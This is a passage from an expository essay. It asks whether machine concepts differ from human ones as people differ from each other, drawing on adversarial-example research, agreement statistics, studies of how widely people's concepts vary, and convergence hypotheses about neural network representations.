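# Do machine concepts differ from human ones as people differ from each other, or are they alien in kind?

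## What is being compared, and what counts as a difference in kind

People sort things under words such as "chair" and "fish", and so do computer programs that recognise pictures or classify texts, but the programs do not always sort as people do. Some researchers think the differences resemble those between one person and another, and others think machine concepts are alien in kind. The disagreement persists partly because these researchers do not all mean the same thing by "alien".

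If one person calls a bar stool a chair and another refuses to, nobody would conclude that either lacks the concept of a chair. It is harder to know what to conclude when an image classifier, a program that assigns a category label to each picture, labels a photograph of an armchair correctly but labels it "ostrich" after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see.

Unlike the armchair, the ostrich is a real case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that the image-recognition network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published sample an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They called such pictures adversarial examples, a term still used for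 inputs altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies them.

Other machine errors occur without tampering. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training and testing but isn't what makes something a member of the category. For example, grass in the background might predict cows. Texture bias is the tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than shape when the two conflict.

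### Concepts and their extensions

A concept, in the broad sense needed to compare people and machines, is whatever a person or system uses to sort cases under a word or category and to draw conclusions about them. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. The abilities view is closest to what an experiment can record, since on that view the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to make certain inferences about them. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, work in psychology and philosophy tends to require that a concept can be used in deliberate thought, and many theorists add that it must combine freely with other concepts.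 An image classifier that only outputs labels would probably have no concepts by that standard, whereas the broad definition allows it to be compared with people.

The extension of a concept is the set of all cases, tested or not, to which the concept applies. The extension of "chair" includes chairs that nobody has photographed and chairs that nobody has built yet. A test covers only a few hundred or a few thousand items, so two concepts can match on every item in it and differ elsewhere. Two judges who disagree on 3% of all items still have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing on every item in a random sample of 100.

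Even that modest assurance holds only for the kind of item the test samples. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around a picture. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes less than a tenth that size made it get every digit wrong. A random test can therefore miss a region of disagreement that a deliberate search would find.

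A judge's answers can differ from the extension of the judge's concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, the stored information that a thinker uses to categorise things and reason about them. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles will misapply the word, but on many philosophers' view the concept still refers to arthritis, because facts outside the thinker's head help to fix what it refers to. Similarly, the classifier that labelled an armchair "ostrich" may have a concept with the human extension and apply it badly, or it may correctly apply a concept whose extension includes some pictures that look like armchairs to people. We cannot tell which from the labels alone. They are evidence about the extension, but how good that evidence is depends on one's theory of what fixes extensions.

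How much a disagreement matters also depends on the item. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty college students whether various things belonged to various categories. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but they divided over bookends. An item is a clear case if nearly everyone agrees on it and a borderline case if people divide. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, describe the modern attitude to borderline cases as "faultless disagreement", meaning that there are several equally competent ways to apply a vague word. How often people divide has to be measured, but the principle already separates the two opening examples, since the stool is a borderline chair and the armchair is a clear one.

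### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two judges give the same answer. It flatters judges whose answers are lopsided, because two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will coincide most of the time whether or not they look at the items. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

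kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept the same proportion of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two judges look at 100 pictures and answer "Is this a chair?" for each one. In one case each judge says "yes" to 50 pictures, and in the other each says "yes" to 90.

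| | Each says "yes" to 50 | Each says "yes" to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 40 | 81 |
| Both say "no" | 40 | 1 |
| Only one says "yes" | 20 | 18 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 | (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0 |

The judges who say "yes" 90 times agree on more pictures, but their answers give no evidence that they are responding to the same pictures. They could expect to agree as often if each ignored the pictures and answered at random, with a 90% chance of saying "yes" each time.

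The same effect appears in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified texts from 14 political science studies by hand and measured their own agreement. On one set of texts, about commercial issues, pairs of them agreed 90% of the time on average, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two judges, was only 0.37. Few of those texts fell under the category, so most of the agreement was on "no" answers. A worked example in *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) has the same 80% raw agreement as the balanced case above, but a kappa of 0.375 instead of 0.6.

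*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a defect. Gwet objects that the usual estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as if the judge had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach when the items are nearly all alike. Either way, it is not safe to compare kappas from different sets of items, because the balance of categories may differ. It helps to have the raw agreement figure alongside each kappa.

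Neither measure tracks accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, counts how often a model's answer matches the human answer, whether or not the human answer is right. Accuracy and agreement with people can differ widely. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,200 short videos, where the task was to predict whether two objects would touch. Their best model was right 73.2% of the time and people were right 74.2% of the time, but the model's majority answer over repeated training runs differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the videos. Researchers also use kappa to measure how far two judges are right and wrong on the same items, which they call error consistency.

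### The human-human baseline

A score for agreement between a machine and a person means little without the human-human baseline, which is the level of agreement that people reach with one another on the same items under the same conditions. A kappa of 0.6 between a machine and a person is poor if two people reach 0.9, but it is about as high as one could expect if two people also reach 0.6.

Setting a baseline involves three choices, and each can change the conclusion. One is whether to compare individuals or groups. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for agreement among people and 0.48 for agreement between their best model and people. They obtained the 0.91 by splitting about a hundred raters per video into two halves and comparing the majority answer of each half. Majorities cancel out individual quirks, so two single raters would very likely agree less. The result shows that the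 model departs from the human consensus far more than one half of the raters departs from the other, but it doesn't show how the difference between the model and one person compares with the difference between two people.

The choice of people also matters. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the human baseline came from the three authors, all doctoral students in political science. All but the oldest of the 13 language models agreed with these students about as well as the students agreed with each other. On these tasks, the 165 crowd workers the study recruited online agreed with the students substantially less than the recent language models did.

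Agreement between people can be a low baseline for judging a machine. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters labelling outcomes reached a kappa of only 0.17 with one another, so a machine could match that baseline while agreeing with people only slightly more than chance would predict. James makes the more general point that agreement shows that judges apply a scheme consistently, not that they are measuring what they set out to measure. Whether matching even a high baseline is enough to credit a machine with the human concept is a separate question.

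### Four readings of "alien in kind"

Calling a machine's concept alien in kind means that it differs from people's concepts in a way that no person's concepts differ from another's. This claim has at least four precise versions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

In one sense, a machine differs in kind if its **distance** from people is greater than people's distance from each other. Agreement scores test this directly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives an example from a task with two possible answers and ten participants per item. On the items that all ten participants classified the same way, four models agreed with people between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is outside the human range under any plausible baseline. But distance alone is a weak sense of "kind", because it comes in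 degrees and because careless or untrained people can also fall outside a baseline, as the crowd workers show.

**Structure.** A machine's errors may have a pattern that no person's errors show. Which mistakes occur together and what triggers them matter more here than how many there are. A network that labels an armchair an ostrich after an invisible change to the picture seems to make such an error, though whether people are wholly immune to these changes is an empirical question. Szegedy and colleagues found that many pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different examples, so the error does not look like a random fault in one program. Li and colleagues found that their models shared errors with each other more than with people. Of the videos that at least one of two models got wrong, both got 41% wrong on average; for a model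 and the human majority, the figure was 26%. A difference in structure requires a pattern that no person shows, but this comparison used only the majority's answers, so some raters may have erred much as the models did.

Machine concepts may differ from human ones in content, since a machine may sort by something that people cannot express. Philosophers have long allowed for concepts out of human reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Christopher Peacocke on concepts that human beings may never acquire because of their intellectual limitations. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a machine version among its hypotheses about adversarial examples, which is that networks may pick up features that predict the right label very well but are too brittle and incomprehensible for people to use. It also reports that there was no consensus on the explanation. A concept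 is alien in this sense only if people could not grasp it even with help. Lacking a word for it is not enough, since people can coin one. Agreement scores give little evidence about this, because a system could rely on such a feature and still give the human answer on every item in a test.

One possible difference in kind is that a machine may make errors that can't be corrected by the explanations one would offer a person, such as a clearer definition, an example, or a remark about something overlooked. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task by rewriting the instructions with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse. Their decline is thin evidence of anything alien, since it rests on one task with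 100 texts and longer instructions can confuse people too, but this is the right sort of test. An image classifier that takes no instructions can't be tested this way. The nearest equivalent is to train it further, which is different from explaining the error to it.

The same case can count as different in kind on one of these readings and not on another. Nakamura and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B among the models whose agreement with people is comparable to the human level, so it is unremarkable by distance, yet clearer instructions made it worse on the task where they helped people. The crowd workers lie outside the baseline by distance but, being people, cannot be alien on any of the other readings. A classifier could also agree with people about ordinary photographs as often as people agree with each other, yet label an armchair an ostrich when the picture has been altered to fool it. It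 would pass on distance if the test contained no altered pictures, but fail on structure. Calling a model human-like is therefore not very informative without saying which reading the evidence concerns.

### Goals stated in human words

The question matters in practice to anyone trying to find out what goals a trained system has, because what a goal covers depends on what the concepts in it cover. Suppose that engineers examine a delivery robot and conclude that it has the goal of never driving at a person. This should reassure them only if the robot's concept of a person covers the same cases as theirs. If it leaves out people in carnival costume, the robot could drive into a parade even though the engineers had worded its goal correctly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues for this reason that a machine must share people's concepts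 before it can share their values. It develops the argument for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what an agent wants from what it does, and shows that a learner which neglects the agent's concepts can make systematic errors about the agent's values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case more broadly, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science. The kind of difference matters here as much as its size. If the robot's concept is only somewhat off, the engineers may be able to correct it by explaining the cases it misses, but if it has content that people cannot express, they cannot state the robot's goal accurately.

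## How much people's concepts differ from one another

People do not fully share concepts, so a machine that disagrees with one person may be answering as another would. Comparing machines with people requires knowing how often people disagree, whether they disagree about borderline cases or clear ones, whether they fall into groups that answer alike, whether they notice their differences, and whether talking removes them. Psychologists have established a good deal about borderline cases and about whether people notice their differences, less about groups, and very little about the effect of talking.

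### Borderline cases

The evidence on borderline cases goes back to McCloskey and Glucksberg, whose students disagreed about whether bookends are furniture. In each of two sessions, the students judged whether an item belonged to a category for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit". Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The judges disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, and often changed their own answers about those items between sessions. They kept to their answers for highly typical items and for items unrelated to the category.

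The repeat session matters because people can disagree even when they draw a category's boundary in the same place. Suppose two students are unsure whether bookends are furniture, and each says "yes" half the time. They will disagree with each other half the time, but each will contradict their own earlier answer just as often. Disagreement between people is evidence of a stable difference in their concepts only to the extent that they disagree with each other more often than they contradict themselves.

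McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed their data and found that the probability of people judging an item to be a member mostly followed its typicality. He attributed the systematic exceptions partly to unfamiliar items and to associations that make a thing seem typical of a category without making it a member. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives some of Hampton's own borderline cases: people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and only just excluded sponges from kitchen utensils and tomatoes from vegetables.

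Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, gave 104 people short descriptions and asked which of two opposite words applied, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, or whether dusk is day or night. From the patterns of answers, they estimated that each word had about five to seven variants of its meaning in the population. These are differences in extension, since the participants were deciding what each word applies to. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases to estimate roughly the most that people could differ, so the result doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones.

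### Counting concepts of a penguin

In a larger 2023 study, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues asked people how similar familiar things are to one another. They recruited 1,799 people online in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals, including finches, penguins, seals and whales, and half about ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Joe Biden. Each person was assigned one animal or politician as a target, with about 90 people per target. They then saw all 36 pairs of the other nine and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch.

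People answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. The paper reports that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and concludes that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures for agreement between people cannot be plain agreement rates. When a question has two possible answers, two random people agree about half the time if opinion splits evenly and more often if it doesn't, so no word could have an agreement rate as low as 33%. Comparing 88% with 50% therefore probably exaggerates how much people differ.

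The main analysis doesn't depend on that figure. It grouped the people who had answered about the same target so that members of a group gave similar answers to the 36 questions. Using more groups explains the answers better, but giving each person a separate group would be useless. To balance fit and simplicity, the researchers used a statistical rule called the Chinese restaurant process, which treats people as customers who arrive one at a time and choose a table. In their version, the *n*th customer joins a table that already has *x* people with probability *x*/*n*, and starts a new table with probability 1/*n*. The method then adjusts the groups to fit the answers. The researchers set the expected noise so that two answers from the same group would match 88% of the time, the rate at which people agreed with themselves.

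With 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The low end of the animal range is weak evidence that people's concepts differ, because the seating rule alone would put 100 people into about five groups on average, without any data from their answers. However, the researchers found similar ranges when they replaced the rule with one that treats every possible grouping as equally likely.

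A sample will miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The basic formula is:

estimated total = groups observed + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *n* is the number of people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ is the number with two. If 90 people form eight groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 8 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 12. The study used a refined formula that also includes the numbers of groups with three and four members. Its estimates ran from about 5 to 50 variants per word, which the paper summarises as at least ten to thirty for common nouns.

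Even if a concept has many variants, nearly everyone could hold the same one, so Marti and colleagues also calculated the probability that two random people hold the same variant. It was around 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, senior author Celeste Kidd put it at around 12% for penguins. That is slightly below the paper's range for animals, but with either figure, most pairs of people would hold measurably different concepts of a penguin by this method.

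A second experiment used features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of these animals or politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The same clustering method gave 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues also report that the number of groups per word was similar in the two experiments, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but this is weak evidence because two unrelated lists of numbers in this range would score nearly as high. The stronger evidence is that a different kind of question gave roughly the same amount of variety.

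### Whether these are different concepts

People can disagree about whether penguins are heavy and still agree about which birds are penguins. As Scientific American notes, nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. The experiments measured what people associate with penguins and how they compare them with other animals. In the terms of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that is closer to a person's conception of penguins than to the concept itself. On the broader definition, these are real differences between concepts, because they affect the conclusions people draw about penguins. But they don't show whether the concepts differ in extension, and two people in different groups could pick out exactly the same birds.

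Some of the differences may come from how people interpret the question rather than from their concepts of penguins. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may differ over what "graceful" means. Similarity also depends on which features are compared. A penguin is more like a dolphin than a finch in where it lives, but more like a finch in its anatomy. Two people who give opposite answers might each accept the other's once they know which comparison was meant. Marti and colleagues reply that a consistent difference in answers must still come from some underlying difference between people. That seems right, but the difference could be in what comes to mind first.

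The 12% figure is therefore not a baseline for a machine that sorts photographs of birds. People's disagreement about penguins doesn't excuse a classifier that labels a clear photograph of one "albatross", because people agree on which bird such a photograph shows.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (*Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, 2025) tried to separate disagreement over hard cases from disagreement that persists on clear ones. They had 253 people adjust the features of cartoon faces, passing each face from person to person until it looked as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as they could make it. Another 684 people then rated the faces for six emotions. When the researchers combined these ratings into scores for positive and negative emotion, raters differed most over the ambiguous faces. The average distance between two raters' scores was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy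 ones and 0.71 for sad ones. On the "happy" scale alone, though, people differed more over the happy faces than over the ambiguous ones, and they differed less when the label was obviously wrong for the face. This suggests that people disagreed much more about how happy a happy face looked than about whether it was happy or sad.

People therefore disagree mostly about borderline cases when they decide what belongs to a category, but they can also disagree about clear cases when they say what a thing is like or how strongly a word applies to it. A machine that misjudges whether a clear case belongs to a category differs from people in a way that we would not expect from either kind of human disagreement.

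### Abstract words

We might expect people to differ more over "justice" than over "penguin", since nobody can point at justice. *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared 20 adults on 90 words, using their ratings of how the words relate in meaning and recordings of their brain activity. On both measures, people differed more from each other as the words became more abstract. The words were Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to "relationship" and "effect", according to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*.

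Wang and Bi's brain result is now in doubt. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, a conference poster by Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), reports that brain activity was more consistent across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones, the opposite of what Wang and Bi found. The researchers analysed brain scans from three experiments, with 806 nouns and 111 participants in all. The pattern held in all three, and after they allowed for word length, frequency and the age at which people learn a word. The poster does not address Wang and Bi's ratings, which are closer to what a comparison with machines would use. That part of their result still stands, though it comes from only 20 people.

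Martí and colleagues (2019) found no such difference. They estimated about five variants per word for both political words such as "justice" and "equality" and everyday words such as "day" and "sun". This doesn't refute the idea that abstract words vary more, because the researchers chose difficult cases for every word, and "day" looks as contentious as "justice" if one asks mainly about dusk. It remains unclear how much lower a human-human baseline should be for an abstract word, so the safest course is to measure it for each word.

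### Colour without sight

People can also reach a shared understanding from very different experience. The philosopher John Locke, however, held that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean a texture (recounted in Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*).

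*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Kim, Aheimer and colleagues questioned 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults about colour (*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, 2021). Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and were less confident about two books. When explaining the colour of things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

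Part of the experiment used invented objects, so participants could not have memorised the answers. The researchers described an imaginary island whose people used objects such as green gems for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals. Participants judged how likely the next object of each type was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers. The blind participants evidently understood in general what colours are for and why things have them, and Barratt concludes that this understanding almost certainly came from language.

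Their knowledge of particular colours was much patchier. In the 2019 study, blind and sighted people sorted the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The rank correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. This would be odd if blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest property to describe. Kim, Elli and Bedny suggest that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not whether it is pink.

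*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same study. It notes that only sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, and infers from such gaps that blind people's knowledge of vision remains limited. The two conclusions are compatible, because someone can understand how colour works without knowing the colour of a flamingo.

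In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work to include a language model in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. Both groups gave higher numbers for objects whose purpose calls for many colours, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects like an instruction manual. The researchers then correlated each participant's answers with the average answers of a reference group of 40 sighted people. The mean correlation was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. They also asked the same questions of an older version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text, and its answers correlated at about 0.50 with those of individuals in either group.

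On these numbers the model was further from sighted people than blind people were, but the figures are not quite comparable. The human figures compare individuals with an average of 40 people, which tends to raise the correlation, while the GPT-4 figure compares individuals with a single set of answers. A finer comparison used the difference in colours within pairs of similar objects, such as the two books. On this measure the model's answers correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but only 0.23 with the sighted group's, while the two human groups correlated at 0.51. Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways.

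Blind people's knowledge of colour can also fall outside a human baseline. When people in the 2019 study sorted animals by colour, individual sighted people's sortings correlated with the sighted group's at 0.53 on average, and individual blind people's at 0.12. A machine that scored 0.12 would lie well outside the human range if the baseline included only sighted people. Yet the blind participants differed mostly because they lacked facts that anyone could tell them.

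### Groups, awareness and repair

If people's concepts fall into a limited number of variants, a machine that matches none of them would stand out even if its overall agreement with people were unremarkable. The evidence for such groups is suggestive. Marti and colleagues drew a map that places people with similar answers close together, and people in the same group, as identified by a clustering method, mostly appeared near each other. But the map and the groups come from the same answers, so the map is not independent evidence for the groups. The clustering method would also find groups if people varied smoothly, for instance in how much weight they gave to anatomy and how much to habitat, because it would divide that range into sections. Their analysis compares different groupings with each other but does not test grouping against smooth variation.

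There is better evidence against the opposite extreme, that everyone has their own concept. If they did, each new question should split the groups further, but in the 2019 study, adding questions left the estimated number of variants roughly stable. Marti and colleagues nevertheless expect that more questions about difficult cases would reveal more variety, so the exact number means little. Blind people do not seem to share their own scheme of animal colours either. Blind individuals' colour sortings correlated with the blind group's at only 0.18, hardly better than with the sighted group's. Most of these questions had no right answer, so the results don't settle whether human misunderstandings are few and structured, as some tests of language models assume, or how often people make the same mistakes.

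People are bad at noticing that others differ from them. After each similarity judgement in the 2023 study, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer. Their average guess was about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose much higher only for answers that nearly everyone shared. Martí and colleagues found a similar tendency in 2019, when participants judged borderline cases.

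Both papers describe this as overestimating agreement, but mainly people with unusual answers do so. If a question splits people 80 to 20 and everyone guesses that two thirds of people share their answer, the majority's guess is too low and the minority's is far too high. People in a small minority typically don't know that they are in one, so a machine that gives an odd answer with full confidence is not, for that reason alone, behaving differently from a person. Participants were guessing about strangers without seeing anyone else's answers, so the studies do not show how quickly two people would notice a difference in conversation.

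Whether talking resolves these differences is the least studied of the four features, although it bears most directly on whether a machine's errors are of a human kind. Kidd advises people who disagree to "hash it out" and ask each other what they mean, but her experiments did not test whether this works. Liu and colleagues suggest that different sources of disagreement may need different remedies. Two people who are both unsure about bookends could agree on a rule, whereas two people with different ideas of a penguin might first have to discover that they differ. The closest thing to a test is the study by Nakamura and colleagues, in which sharper written definitions raised agreement among the human coders, but it covered only one task and three people from the same field. A better test would let people who disagree talk, then question them separately about cases they had not discussed.

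## The view that machines differ from people as people differ from each other

People differ so much over penguins that a machine could disagree with any one of them without being very strange. The case for treating machine concepts as one more variation on human ones runs as follows:

1. People who count as sharing a concept already vary widely in how they apply it and what they associate with it.
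2. The world has a structure that any good learner must pick up, whatever the learner is made of.
3. Models trained on more data, and on human language, come to represent things more like one another and more as people do.
4. So the differences that remain between machines and people are of a familiar sort, or are shrinking towards it.

The research on penguins and borderline cases supports the claim about people. The claim about the world's structure is best known from John Wentworth, who researches how to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. The claim about models is best known from Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT. Neither Wentworth nor Huh's team compares how much machines differ from people with how much people differ from each other, so the conclusion goes beyond their work.

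### Natural abstractions

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He defines an abstraction as a summary of part of the world that keeps only the information relevant "far away" from it. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, if a gas is modelled as balls bouncing around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until only the quantities that never change are predictable: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. In statistical terms, the details of two distant systems are independent given their summaries.

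Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems have a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. If he is right, a machine that learned to predict the physical world would learn roughly our concepts of trees and cars, even if nobody tried to teach it those concepts.

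Wentworth's examples make the first claim plausible for physics, but they do not test the other two. He wrote that the tools for a test did not yet exist. He proposed an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment, so that researchers could see whether it finds recognisably human ones in the real world. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out proofs of several of his theoretical results in *Natural Abstractions*, but criticised the project's progress and methods.

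In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader objected that people use different abstractions even though their brains are nearly identical. For example, some ancient cultures had no number zero. The reader suggested separating the claim that an abstraction is useful from the stronger claim that it is the only natural one, since only the second implies that a machine will share our abstractions. Another reader described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by tracking an imagined third island against the stars. Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge.

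Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions, and that people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so none is arbitrarily close to another. Two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow therefore can't have concepts that differ only very slightly. He thinks this explains how people learn what a word means from a few examples.

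This reply is in tension with the claim that people's concepts vary widely. If people have a dozen variants of "penguin", either the variants are not natural abstractions or natural abstractions can be very similar to each other. Probably the best way to reconcile the two is to say that the world determines which birds are penguins but not whether people think of penguins as heavy. The view then predicts that machines will agree with people about clear cases and differ from them mainly where people differ from each other. A machine labelling an image of an armchair "ostrich" is a problem for that prediction, unless people turn out to be susceptible to such images too.

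The prediction is also more likely to hold for some words than for others. A third reader pointed out that a machine can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes. That is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which depends partly on human social instincts that a machine need not have. Many of the goals people would like to give a machine use words like "justice".

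### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Whether different learners converge is easier to study in neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are pictures and sentences, and the world that produces them is outside the cave.

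Two networks' lists may differ in length and can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those ten captions belong to the ten pictures, the score for that item is 0.3. In general:

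score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

Here *k*, the number of neighbours, is 10. Identical neighbourhoods score 1, and unrelated ones score about *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or roughly 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also resembled vision models more closely, although many of the models had learned from only text or only pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. However, the highest similarity score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference still to be explained.

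They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. At its best, the similarity it gives to observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

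PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

If lightning and thunderclouds occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is log 8. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Pictures of lightning and thunderclouds would then occur together as often as descriptions of them do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same similarities.

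Real data breaks that assumption, because many captions fit one picture and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the match to be limited by the information the two sources share. The idea seems to work for colour. They found that the way colour words occur together in text gives roughly the layout of colours that people perceive, and so does the way colours occur together in images. This fits the finding that people blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from language.

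### Tests of the hypothesis

Several tests published in 2026 weakened the hypothesis but did not refute it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise just because networks get larger. Larger networks represent each input with more numbers and have more layers to search for the best match, and both make chance resemblance more likely. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, recomputed the score each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

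After this correction, much of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of representations disappeared. On one standard measure of layout, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

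Even the agreement about neighbours may be shallow. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that 1,024 pictures are too few to offer close matches. If the collection contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will both pick them as neighbours of a car. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a caption naming the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

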